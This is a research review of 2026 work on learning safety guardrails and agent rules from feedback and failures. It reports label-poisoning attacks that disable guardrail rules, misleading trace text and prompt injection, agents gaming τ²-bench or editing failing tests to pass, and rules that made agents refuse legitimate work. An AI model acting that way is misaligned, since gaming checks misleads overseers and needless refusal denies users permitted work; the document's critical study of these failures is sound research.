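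A fairer test includes the events that VEPA's rules leave undecided. When Nguyen and colleagues had a language model decide those events with the rules as context, VEPA still scored higher than LiSA. VEPA also kept its lead over longer periods, but the lead became less certain. After 30 rounds, VEPA scored 0.85 (standard deviation 0.07) and LiSA scored 0.81 (standard deviation 0.06).

The researchers also removed parts of VEPA to see what each contributed. Removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.13, replacing the search with one that kept only the latest candidate lowered it by 0.04, and removing the evidence gate lowered it by 0.03. These tests included every event in the stream and counted abstentions as errors. This scoring penalizes the gate, which leaves more events undecided by keeping some rules inactive, so the 0.03 drop probably understates how much the gate improves the decisions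 VEPA does make.

### Few reports, wrong reports and malicious reports

VEPA kept its lead when labels were scarce:

| Share of events with labels | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

These scores again cover only the events that VEPA's rules decided. If the stream contained all 3,293 events, 5% would be about 165 labels. Each rule needs at least 13 labels, so VEPA may have decided many fewer events in this setting.

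When Nguyen and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, VEPA scored 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. They conclude that VEPA is more robust to wrong labels. VEPA did score highest, but its score was 0.05 lower than on correct labels, a drop about as large as LiSA's (0.04) and larger than AGrail's (0.01).

This much noise is also a problem for VEPA's gate. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule will appear to be wrong 10% of the time, twice the 5% limit. Such a rule can still become active by luck, since there is about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) that 13 labels in a row are correct. But as more labels arrive, its apparent error rate will approach 10%, and VEPA will probably deactivate it. The active rules may therefore have covered far fewer events than before, and a score limited to covered events would not show this. LiSA's lower threshold tolerates more noise. Even with 20% of labels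 wrong, a perfect policy would eventually pass, because 11 supporting reports and three contradictions are enough.

Malicious users can aim their false reports at one kind of case. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues corrupted labels at a rate of 10%, only in cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. VEPA scored 0.83. The next best method, at 0.81, must have been one of the two older rule learners, since LiSA scored about 0.78 and AGrail about 0.75. These scores are averages over the whole stream, so they don't show how well VEPA handled prompt injection, which is what such an attacker would care about.

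An attacker could also try to switch off a good rule. A VEPA rule with 13 to 31 supporting labels and no contradictions becomes inactive after a single false report. If the rule is against leaking data, the decision then passes to the language model until enough new evidence accumulates. A rule with hundreds of consistent labels can stay active despite several false ones.

False reports seem to make related guardrails refuse harmless requests more readily than they make them miss attacks. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail whose memory pairs the conditions for blocking a request with those for allowing a similar harmless one. When 20% of its feedback falsely labeled harmless requests as harmful, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When the false feedback instead labeled harmful requests as harmless, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%.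 An attacker who could write directly into the memory raised wrongful refusals to 32.1%, but giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought the rate back to 10.8%. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) similarly found that a single bad episode can teach a defense an overly broad rule, and that mistaken judgments of harm can do so without an attacker. Testing new rules on legitimate requests only partly solved the problem.

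LiSA's and VEPA's gates give every report the same weight, whoever sends it. Five complaints from one employee can activate a LiSA policy as easily as one complaint each from five unconnected people. The Beta formula is valid only if the reports are independent, and they aren't independent if the people sending them share a workplace, a grievance or a misunderstanding. Weighting reports by source, or counting each person once, would help.

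### From recorded events to real users

In LiSA's simulation, every mistake led to a report by the end of the day. Real users would report some mistakes much more often than others. Someone whose request the guardrail refuses notices immediately and has a reason to complain. When the guardrail lets private data out, the person who asked may be happy with the answer, and the person whose data leaked may never find out. False alarms would therefore be overrepresented in real reports and missed cases underrepresented, so permissive policies would gather support faster than restrictive ones. Both systems allow a stricter gate for permissive rules, which might compensate, but the experiments used the same gate for permissive and restrictive rules.

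Researchers disagree about how much a program can learn from ordinary users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on feedback from real conversations improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is more useful than it appears, because language models used as judges often miss the improvements it produces. Both studies are about the quality of chatbot answers, so they are only indirect evidence about safety reports.

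Reports would be more useful if they included reasons. LiSA and VEPA learn only whether an action should have gone through. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a trusted developer's feedback to revise its understanding of a company's written policies before deployment. On new variants of airline tasks where the written policy was misleading, the agent succeeded 31% of the time after learning only whether it had passed or failed, which left it to guess which part of the policy was wrong. When the developer also explained what it should have done, it succeeded 74% of the time.

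The benchmark labels are also less certain than the scores make them seem. Two of VEPA's three benchmarks come from *AgentAuditor* (2025), which provides a strict and a lenient version of the labels for ambiguous cases. Results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 differed by 10.3 percentage points between the two versions, which is more than VEPA's lead over LiSA in the main test. A company that adopts VEPA would have to choose a standard before it could tell whether a new rule was an improvement.

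There is some evidence from live use, but for a different kind of guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor since April 2026. It looks for new kinds of attacks and harmful content in real traffic, and staff confirm each one before an update begins. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human intervention. The system retrains the guardrail, so an update does not produce a rule that someone could read, correct or remove.

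People can read and correct VEPA's rules, but its formal guarantee covers only the steps after a language model fills in the event form. Suppose an employee sends a confidential file to a contractor, and the model records the recipient as internal. The rule against sending confidential data outside the organization is not triggered, so the file is sent. The verifier would not detect this error, because the rules are consistent and VEPA applied them correctly to a false description. An attacker might cause such an error by putting misleading text in the trace.

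The form also limits what VEPA can learn because VEPA cannot add fields to it, much as the list of predicates limits AutoSpec. If two actions need opposite decisions but have identical entries on the form, further reports only add contradictory labels, and the gate will probably keep any rule about them inactive.

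## Customer-service agents: from a failed conversation to a drafted rule

Companies usually give their customer-service agents a written policy to follow. The record of a failed conversation contains much more than the corrections that LiSA and VEPA learn from. It includes what the customer said, which documents the agent read, and what it changed in the company's database. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had a language model read records like these, diagnose each failure and draft rules to prevent it.

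The agent runs on Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The same model acts as the "editor" that drafts the rules. The tests used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customers of an airline or an online shop. A conversation scores 1 if the final database matches a reference answer and the agent has given the customer the required information, and 0 otherwise.

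A script splits the company policy into separate documents without changing its wording, such as one on booking flights and one on modifying reservations. The agent uses an entry document to determine which of them to load. The editor can add, rewrite or delete rules only in a section at the end of each document, and it can't edit the policy. The rules section begins with a statement that the policy takes precedence over any conflicting rule.

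### A wrong baggage charge

In the paper's worked example, a customer's reservation should have had four bags, all free. The agent recorded two as chargeable and took $100 from the customer's card. It failed the same task in all six reruns.

Small models are bad at finding facts in long conversations, so a script prepares an "evidence pack" for the editor. In this case, the pack contained the wrong number of chargeable bags, the extra payment, and a list of the documents the agent had loaded. The agent had loaded the entry and modifications documents but not the booking document, which was the only one that stated the free baggage allowance.

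The editor concluded that the agent had miscounted "because it did not load the 'Book flight' section of the policy". It drafted a rule, to go in the entry document, that told the agent to load both the modification and booking documents whenever a customer wants to modify baggage. The program then ran each of 31 tasks six times with the old rules and six times with the new ones. The new rules produced seven more successes, so the program kept them. Since the program tests up to four edits together, the baggage rule may not account for the whole gain.

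The benchmark has 10 airline tasks that involve the baggage allowance. Zhang and colleagues ran each four times before any rules existed and again after the first round of drafting:

| | Loaded the booking document | Successes when loaded | Successes when not loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 of 40 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 28 |
| After | 16 of 40 | 12 of 16 | 6 of 24 |

The agent loaded the booking document only slightly more often than before. A second rule probably helped more, because it copied the allowance formula into the modification document and the agent no longer needed the booking document to get the charge right.

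Total successes rose from 6 to 18, matching a standard agent with the whole policy in its prompt. The rules therefore repaired damage that splitting the policy had caused. Someone who noticed the problem could have fixed it by stating the allowance in both documents, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately left such defects for the editor to find.

### Checks on the drafts

A 12-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes as an editor, so ordinary code checks its work first. Any evidence the editor quotes must appear word for word in the evidence pack. A rule can't contain a database key or any amount not stated in the policy, which blocks rules that would correct only one customer's bill.

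The editor then reviews each new or rewritten rule against the company policy twice, independently, looking for a conversation with a different customer in which following the rule would break the policy. The program blocks the rule only if both reviews find one. This self-review blocked 30 of 220 edits, and the code checks blocked 10. For 21 of the 30, at least one review found the rule would stop the agent from doing something the policy allows.

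The editor also has a memory of edits that failed self-review or later did harm, along with the reasons. It receives this memory as input whenever it diagnoses a new failure, which should keep it from proposing the same bad rule again.

The model that drafts the rule also reviews it, so if it misreads the policy while drafting, it may repeat the mistake in both reviews. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the system with individual checks removed, so it is unclear how much each check contributes.

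### Retests and the five reverted rules

The program retests each batch of edits on about 16 tasks that the agent failed and 16 that it had always solved. It keeps the batch if the new rules produce at least four more successes than the old ones.

The program also reruns the old rules because luck affects which tasks end up in each group. When Zhang and colleagues reran tasks without changing anything, the success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% on the failed tasks and fell from 100% to 92.9% on the tasks the agent had always solved. Comparing the new rules with the original results instead of the rerun results would have reversed 22 of the 60 decisions.

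The program kept 27 of the 60 batches. In simulations, a batch with no effect had a 31% chance of passing, so some of the surviving rules may do nothing. Each full set of rules also had to pass an evidence gate, a comparison on 200 further tasks.

A batch can succeed overall even if one of its rules does harm. The program therefore reverts a rule if some task loses at least four of its six successes and the agent cites the rule in at least two of the failed conversations. It reverted five rules this way.

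Zhang and colleagues describe one of the five, a rule that extended a procedure for basic-economy tickets to other cabins. Customers with basic-economy tickets have to upgrade in a separate step before they can change flights. For other cabins, the agent must change the flight and cabin together, because doing it in two steps leaves an extra payment in the database. If the rule extended this two-step procedure, it gave the wrong instruction for other cabins. The rule had passed self-review, but all six runs of one task failed, and the agent cited the rule in every one.

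This method catches a harmful rule only if the harm affects one of the retested tasks and the agent mentions the rule in its reasoning, so other harmful rules could have gone undetected.

### Raising the score by breaking the policy

The retest scores a conversation mostly by its result. Suppose the editor drafts the rule "Cancel a reservation as soon as the customer asks", although the policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes first. Skipping this step leaves the database in the same final state and removes a turn in which a small model could lose track of the task. The rule could therefore raise the score, which would count in favor of keeping it.

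Zhang and colleagues recognize this danger and rely mainly on self-review to guard against it. The reviews of the 30 blocked rules reported no skipped confirmations. Either the editor never drafted a rule that skipped them, or the reviews missed it.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a real run in which an agent got full marks on τ²-bench despite breaking the rules. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation and never checked whether the customer had already flown part of either trip. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround the policy does not permit. However, Choi and colleagues list an upgrade among the expected actions for what appears to be the same task. An editor that learned from this reference answer might draft a rule to upgrade any ticket that can't be canceled, and the retest would reward it.

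Estimates of how often this happens depend on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examined 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a perfect τ²-bench score, and found at least one procedural violation in 48. Many were minor, such as sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of 1,368 retail conversations that found two with full marks in which the agent changed an address without getting confirmation first. Serious violations may be rare in ordinary use, but a program that selects rules by score would favor any rule that made violations that raise the score more common.

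### Missing, unread, unclear or ignored

Before drafting anything, the editor has to decide whether the policy or an existing rule already contains a sentence that would have prevented the failure. If so, it decides whether the agent had loaded that sentence and whether the sentence was clear. The answers determine which edits it may propose:

| Diagnosis | Share | Permitted edit |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance existed | 43.8% | add a rule |
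| The agent had not loaded the guidance | 3.9% | add a rule about what to load |
| The guidance was unclear or wrong | 8.7% | rewrite or delete the rule, or add one if the problem is in the policy |
| The agent ignored clear guidance | 43.6% | keep the guidance and add a more specific rule |

The editor produced 715 valid diagnoses, of which 572 led to proposed additions, 30 to rewrites or deletions, and 113 to no edit. It proposed about 19 additions for every rewrite or deletion. Over two rounds, the shop documents grew by 69% and the airline documents by 83%.

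Much of this growth occurs because the instructions let the editor add a rule even when the agent has ignored a clear one. The shares in the table imply 312 such cases. The other three diagnoses could account for at most 373 of the 572 additions, so at least 199 came from cases where the editor had judged that a clear rule already existed.

A more specific rule can sometimes help. For example, an instruction to subtract the free bags from the total before charging may be more useful than a general statement of the baggage allowance. But an agent that ignores one clear rule may well ignore another. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in only 36.2% of its attempts. Some agents carried out a required check and then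 acted against its result. Another rule requiring the check would do little to fix this. A guardrail that blocks the action after a failed check would address the problem more directly.

Training is another option. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for successful conversations. They then tested the rules and the training separately on the benchmark's official tasks, none of which the program had used for drafting or training:

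| Agent | Airline success rate | Shop success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in the prompt | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| Split policy | 56.0% | 72.6% |
| Split policy and rules | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Split policy and training | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| Split policy, rules and training | 75.5% | 85.1% |

The rules alone helped more than the training alone on airline tasks the agent had never solved, with success rates of 27% and 5%. On airline tasks it had always solved, training did better, at 99% against 93%. The shop results showed the same pattern, although only eight shop tasks had never been solved. This fits the idea that rules supply missing information, while training makes the agent use what it knows more consistently.

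The rules look less impressive when compared with the agent that had the whole policy in its prompt. They scored only one point higher for the airline, so there they mainly undid the effect of the split. Their gain of about five points for the shop could be due to chance. Such improvements also may not carry over to new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), automatically revising the instructions and tools around a model produced no average gain on unseen command-line tasks.

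A record of what the agent read makes failures easier to diagnose. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, agents that failed to comply with a policy had opened only 18.5% of the policies relevant to the task. When the failure was a made-up answer, they had opened 66.4%. A rule about what to read might help in the first case but probably not in the second. The record can't show whether a rule was unclear or the agent ignored it, because that depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the rule's wording.

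The policy itself may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume the policy is correct, whereas Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank for cases where it isn't. They distinguish execution failures, in which the agent breaks the written policy, from alignment failures, in which the agent follows the policy but the policy does not match what the company wants.

The two projects reached opposite conclusions about the same sentence in the airline's policy, which says that travel insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. Some of the benchmark's expected answers also allowed other reasons, such as a work conflict, and Choi and colleagues treated those answers as what the airline intended. PolicyBank therefore broadened the rule. Its first revision allowed an ineligible cancellation, so a later one limited the rule to unforeseen circumstances. Zhang and colleagues' editor drafted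 a rule that allowed only health or weather reasons, and successes on the related tasks rose from 3 of 12 to 9 of 12.

Both changes raised the score because the two projects used different reference answers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such discrepancies would normally count as errors in the benchmark. The failed conversation can't show whether the policy or the reference answer is wrong, so someone has to ask the airline what it wants its insurance to cover.

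### Dividing the work among several agents

In Zhang and colleagues' system, one model diagnoses failures, drafts rules and reviews them. Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, divide similar work among four agents, all language models with different instructions:

1. The Annotator does the task using the current rules.
2. The Decision agent examines the mistakes and chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
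3. The Rule Creator drafts a new rule if the choice was to add one.
4. The Rule Editor revises an existing rule if the choice was to edit one.

MAC (Multi-Agent Constitution Learning) keeps a change if it improves the score on the eight documents that prompted it. It regularly tests the whole constitution on 16 other documents and returns the version that did best. Like Zhang and colleagues' editor, the drafting agents receive a history of rejected changes. They are not allowed to copy specific private details into a rule.

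The main task was to mark private information in court cases, financial conversations and medical reports. What counts as private differed among the three, so the rules had to be learned from labeled examples. Thareja and colleagues compared MAC with GEPA and MIPRO, two programs that optimize a prompt as free text, and with ready-made privacy taggers. These are the F1 scores with a 14-billion-parameter model for the first three methods:

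| Method | Legal | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 0.673 | 0.455 | 0.267 |
| GEPA | 0.501 | 0.288 | 0.168 |
| MIPRO | 0.443 | 0.268 | 0.206 |
| Best ready-made tagger | 0.573 | 0.447 | 0.120 |

MAC beat both prompt optimizers in eight of nine comparisons across three model sizes and three kinds of document, losing only on healthcare with the smallest model. In a separate test of choosing and calling software tools, MAC raised accuracy from 82% to 87.5%, compared with 86% for GEPA and 84.5% for MIPRO.

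The healthcare results are unreliable because each test set had only 16 documents. Thareja and colleagues also tested adding retrieved examples to MAC's constitutions, and compared this with a baseline that used no examples. This baseline should match MAC's main results, but with the 14-billion-parameter model it scored only about 0.16 on healthcare, below both GEPA and MIPRO. MAC's lead on legal documents is more convincing, since the baseline there scored even higher than the main result.

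MAC's diagnosis is also less detailed than Zhang and colleagues'. The Decision agent should add a rule if none covers the mistake and edit the existing rule if one does. MAC has no option for cases where the Annotator failed to follow a clear rule, so the Decision agent may keep rewording a rule that was already fine.

In practice, MAC mostly added rules. Thareja and colleagues found that the smallest model had "a bias toward adding new rules" and that larger models had less trouble with repetitive or poor ones. But even the runs they recorded with the 14-billion-parameter model contained only 132 calls to the Rule Editor, compared with at least 1,000 to the Rule Creator (they capped that sample at 1,000). The Decision agent's instructions may partly explain this, because they describe failing to mark private information as worse than marking too much, and a missed case is usually fixed by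 adding a rule.

The resulting constitutions can be repetitive. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the first three of the finance constitution's 16 rules all required the Annotator to mark names as private.

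## Rules that coding agents accumulate after mistakes

Programmers often do by hand what the customer-service editor does automatically. When a coding agent makes a mistake, its user adds a line to the rule file or tells the agent to add one. The user can also write an executable check, a small program that rejects the agent's work if it contains the mistake.

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers. When asked why they change rules, 78% chose correcting the AI's errors as a reason, and 48% said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. But of 504 rule changes from real projects that Cai and colleagues classified by reason, only 32 (6%) were corrections. They suggest the gap arises because errors stick in developers' memories. The 78% is also a share of developers, not of rule changes, so it includes a developer who has corrected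 one rule and added 20 for other reasons. Many rules also were not written in response to a failure. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) found that 28.7% of the lines in rule files for Cursor, an AI code editor, came from existing templates.

When developers corrected an error, they usually added a rule. Of the 32 corrections, 22 were new rules, seven were edits and three were deletions.

### From a review comment to a rule

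Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe the usual procedure. The two, who work at Microsoft, tried it for four weeks on a platform with more than 35 services:

1. The agent writes or changes some code.
2. It goes through a self-review checklist.
3. A human reviewer comments on the code.
4. If the programmer accepts a comment and thinks the mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere, the programmer adds a rule to the file, subject to the team's normal review of changes.
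5. Every later session loads the updated file.

Each rule has a scope, a constraint, a reason and a link to the event that prompted it. One rule requires every new internal HTTP client (a component that sends requests to other services) to be on a security allowlist, because the program fails at run time if it isn't listed. The file grew from five behavioral rules to 18. Seven came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, four from the team's own analysis and three from errors in production.

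Two of the rules conflicted. One required the code to dispose of every disposable object after use, and the other prohibited disposing of HTTP clients that the framework manages. Someone noticed the conflict during a code review, and the team narrowed the broader rule. VEPA's verifier searches for such overlaps automatically, but when rules are written in ordinary English, a reader has to spot the overlap.

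Another rule looks wrong as printed. The agent had written a condition of the form "not A, or not B, or not C" where it needed "not A, and not B, and not C", and the resulting rule requires "and". That is right if the code should act only when none of the three is true. But a program that must reject an application if the name, address or date is missing needs "or". If an agent followed the rule there, the program would accept an application with only one of the three filled in.

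Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty report that none of nine kinds of mistake recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the team added a rule. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only 11 sessions and a rule gets one exposure for every later session, whatever the session was about. A rule from session 3 therefore gets eight. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing code, and an agent investigating an outage may have no chance to repeat a coding mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the agent with one that lacked the rules. The measure also leaves out any mistakes that a rule causes, so the rule about "and" counts as a success, with 10 exposures and no recurrences.

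### How rule files grow

In that project, people refined rules but rarely removed them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, found the same pattern in 1,867 public repositories. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 individual instructions through the repositories' change histories and found that the average rule file more than tripled in length (+226%). The median file ended with 39 instructions.

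Rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file accounted for about 67% of the instructions that disappeared. The files then began growing again. Among 52 files that Chakrabarti tracked through a first rewrite, growth rose from 2.8% per commit before the rewrite to 4.8% after it.

The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If people mainly deleted rules because they had become outdated, the opposite should happen. Chakrabarti argues that maintainers forget why a rule is there and then don't dare remove it. In the mathematical model, the chance that the reason is still recoverable after *a* commits is:

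recall = e^(−b × a)

The fitted value of *b* is 0.222, so the chance of recall halves about every 3.1 commits. Deletion requires recall, so the probability of deletion shrinks at least as fast, and its sum over all later commits is finite. A fixed share of instructions therefore survives forever. Chakrabarti estimates this share at 74.5%, so the file will keep growing if people add rules at a steady rate.

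Old rules might instead survive because they are good and the bad ones were removed early. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and found that it fit the data worse, but the evidence is still correlational.

Removing a forgotten rule safely is hard because rules can overlap. If two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both brings the mistake back. To be sure which rules in a file of 39 are needed, someone would have to test all 2³⁹ subsets, about 550 billion. A note explaining why each rule exists makes most of that testing unnecessary, but only 0.9% of the instructions had one.

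Chakrabarti tested such notes by having a language model maintain a set of instructions for 51 rounds. The model saw which requirements the output had failed, but not the original instructions behind them. Without notes, it ended up with 211% more instructions than the original set. With notes that only the maintaining model could see, it ended up with 1% more. But the notes didn't help the model find the rules it was missing. With or without notes, the output met only 44% of the requirements, compared with about 86% under the original instructions.

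### Whether rule files help

Researchers disagree about how this text affects the agent. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and token use. Three other studies measured whether agents solved programming tasks: *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), and *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built the customer-service editor).

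| Study | Agents | Tasks | Result with a rule file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124 | median time 29% lower, median output 17% shorter |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | four agent and model pairings | 438 | no significant change in success, cost up about 20% |
| Khatri | Claude Code and Codex | 17 | no measurable change in success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 58 | success up from 50% to between 57% and 64% |

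The two results on cost may both be right. Lulla and colleagues tested only changes of up to 100 lines, and they chose repositories whose rule files described the project's structure and conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with rule files ran more tests and read more files, which costs money. They also found files written by developers did better than files generated by a model, but not significantly better than no file.

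Khatri offers an explanation for the conflicting results on success. A task can show a rule file's effect only if the agent sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted met this condition for one agent but not the other, so studies of different agents could reach different conclusions from the same tasks. Khatri attributed the near misses to design choices and bugs, which the rule file could not have fixed. But with so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

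Zhang and colleagues found that rule files drawn at random from other projects helped as much as rules chosen by experts, with both raising success from 50.0% to 63.8%. They suggest that any rule file makes the agent more careful. A simpler explanation is that the run without rules was unlucky. In their next experiment, an agent with no rules solved 60.3% of the same 58 tasks, and at least three of the seven kinds of rule file had scored below that.

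They also removed 18 rules one at a time. The three rules that seemed to help were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and the four that seemed to hurt were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on 35 tasks and disappears if only changes of more than 10 percentage points count. The success rate did not fall as the number of rules rose to 50, so adding rules may do less harm than the growth of these files suggests.

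A rule written after a mistake is meant to stop that mistake, so general task success is a poor test of it. Rules seem able to change specific behavior. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, agents used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. One of Khatri's repositories had a file warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task with the file in its prompt and 3.7 times without it, although that comparison covers only a few tasks.

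Cai and colleagues measured how well projects followed 160 rules in the five commits before and after each rule changed. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. It peaked at 76% in the commit that changed the rule and fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits afterward. Part of the rise may have come from developers fixing the code themselves when they wrote the rule.

### AgentGuard

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gives a more direct test, because it derives rules from failures and then counts similar failures. It started with 642 recorded failures of coding agents on 382 tasks. It used 461 traces from 282 of those tasks to produce the rules and held out the other 100 for testing.

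AgentGuard turns each trace into a finding that records the situation, the bad action, its result and the supporting evidence. It then drafts a rule with five parts. In one example, an agent was supposed to fix a bug but changed the failing test instead:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| When | the task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | change the test to get around the failure |
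| Unless | the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Instead | fix the code and run the test again |
| Apply at | project changes and validation |

AgentGuard merges duplicate rules, and it lets a general rule replace a specific one only if this doesn't restrict any additional legitimate work. The 461 findings became 15 rules. These rules are instructions that the model reads and can ignore, although Dai and Wang call them guardrails. Before the agent acts, a short main instruction directs it to the rules for that kind of work, so it doesn't have to read all 15.

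Each held-out task consisted of several steps, one of which Dai and Wang's source dataset had deliberately made unsafe, ambiguous or impossible. Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without:

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Problem step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
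| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Some legitimate work refused | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything done correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules prevented many failures, but agents following them refused legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs. The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance (p = 0.199), but the rise in refusals almost certainly isn't. Agents that rightly declined an unsafe step sometimes abandoned the safe steps too. On balance the rules helped, although 65% of runs still had at least one failure.

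This trade-off could be worse in ordinary use. Every test task contained a trap and came from a collection of tasks that some agent had already failed, so the experiment didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt harmless tasks. The test tasks were new, but they used the same repository and the same kinds of trap as the tasks the rules were derived from. The three reviewers who judged the runs could also see which ones had the rules. The experiment didn't compare the rules with a generic list of cautions, so it's unclear how much the 461 traces contributed.

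### 118 failures in one repository

An experiment on held-out tasks gives little evidence about what happens to rules over weeks of daily work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) followed one private repository for six weeks in September and October 2026. The repository contained notes and scripts for a job search, language study and personal administration, and three AI tools edited it every day under a shared set of rules.

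The policy was to turn any mistake that might recur into a written rule or an executable check, and to log the reason. Agents could not change rules without Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's approval. The records yielded 118 failures. Only about half led to something lasting:

| Fix | Failures |
|---|---|
| New or edited prose rule | 23 |
| Code, such as a check or script | 38 |
| Direct correction, with no new rule or check | 57 |

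The largest category was out-of-date documentation, with 48 failures. For instance, a file that states how many skills the agent has (a skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task) becomes wrong when someone adds another. Each new check stopped one form of this failure, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. The count depends heavily on how hard one looks, since audits on a single day found 35 of the 48. Even a dedicated audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only about half of 47 known out-of-date statements per run.

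After the fixes, 39 failures recurred in some form and eight did not. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, in most cases because less than a week passed between the fix and the end of the study. The known outcomes are skewed toward recurrence, because a recurrence could be recorded the next day, while a fix had to go at least seven days without one to count as a success. The 39 recurrences in 47 known cases are therefore not a reliable failure rate for the fixes.

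The rules grew here too, with the main rule file going from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that limited its size. The file shrank, but much of its text moved to other rule files. Total rule text had grown from 4,921 words to 17,366 before a manual cleanup cut it by about a third. By the end of the study it was back up to 15,122 words.

### Replaying old failures with and without their fixes

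If a mistake doesn't come back after a fix, the fix may have worked, but the model may also have improved, or the situation may not have arisen again. Developers can't tell which from a log, but they can by replaying the situation with and without the fix and changing nothing else. If the failure returns only without the fix, the fix is still needed. If it returns either way, the fix doesn't work. If it returns in neither case, the fix may have become unnecessary.

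Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one identical but with the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then did the original task three times in each copy. The 30 runs took 10 minutes in total and cost about $3.55.

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without fix | Failures with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left skill counts out of date | executable check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
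| Quoted a decision that had been reversed | prose rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used an em-dash in a cover letter | executable check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erased unsaved notes with a Git command | executable check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | prose rule | declined the task | declined the task |

Three of the four testable failures did not occur on Sonnet 5.5, even without their fixes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can outlast the failures that prompted them. This is plausible, but only the reversed-decision case tests it for a prose rule. In that case, Sonnet 5.5 read the newest log entry first in all six runs, with or without a rule requiring it. In the em-dash case, both copies contained a written ban, so the replay shows only that the additional check was not needed in those runs. In the Git case, the model saved the notes and never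 tried the dangerous command, so the check had nothing to block.

Three runs are also very few. An agent that makes a mistake one time in 10 will avoid it in all three runs 73% of the time (0.9³). The original incidents show that each failure happened, but not how often, so some may always have been rare. They also involved Claude Opus models and another vendor's tool, while the main replay used Sonnet. A stronger test would first reproduce the failure on the model that made it.

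Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed two of the failures on older Sonnet models. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used an em-dash in two of 12 cover letters, and Sonnet 5.5 in none of six. This suggests improvement, but a model that still made the mistake one time in six would produce six clean letters about a third of the time.

Even so, replay is easy enough to repeat whenever the model changes, and running it 30 times instead of three would answer many of these objections. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test it again. Similarly, *Editing Agent Instructions*, from the open-source project verl-omni, tells contributors to try the task without the proposed rule first and not to add the rule if the agent already behaves correctly.

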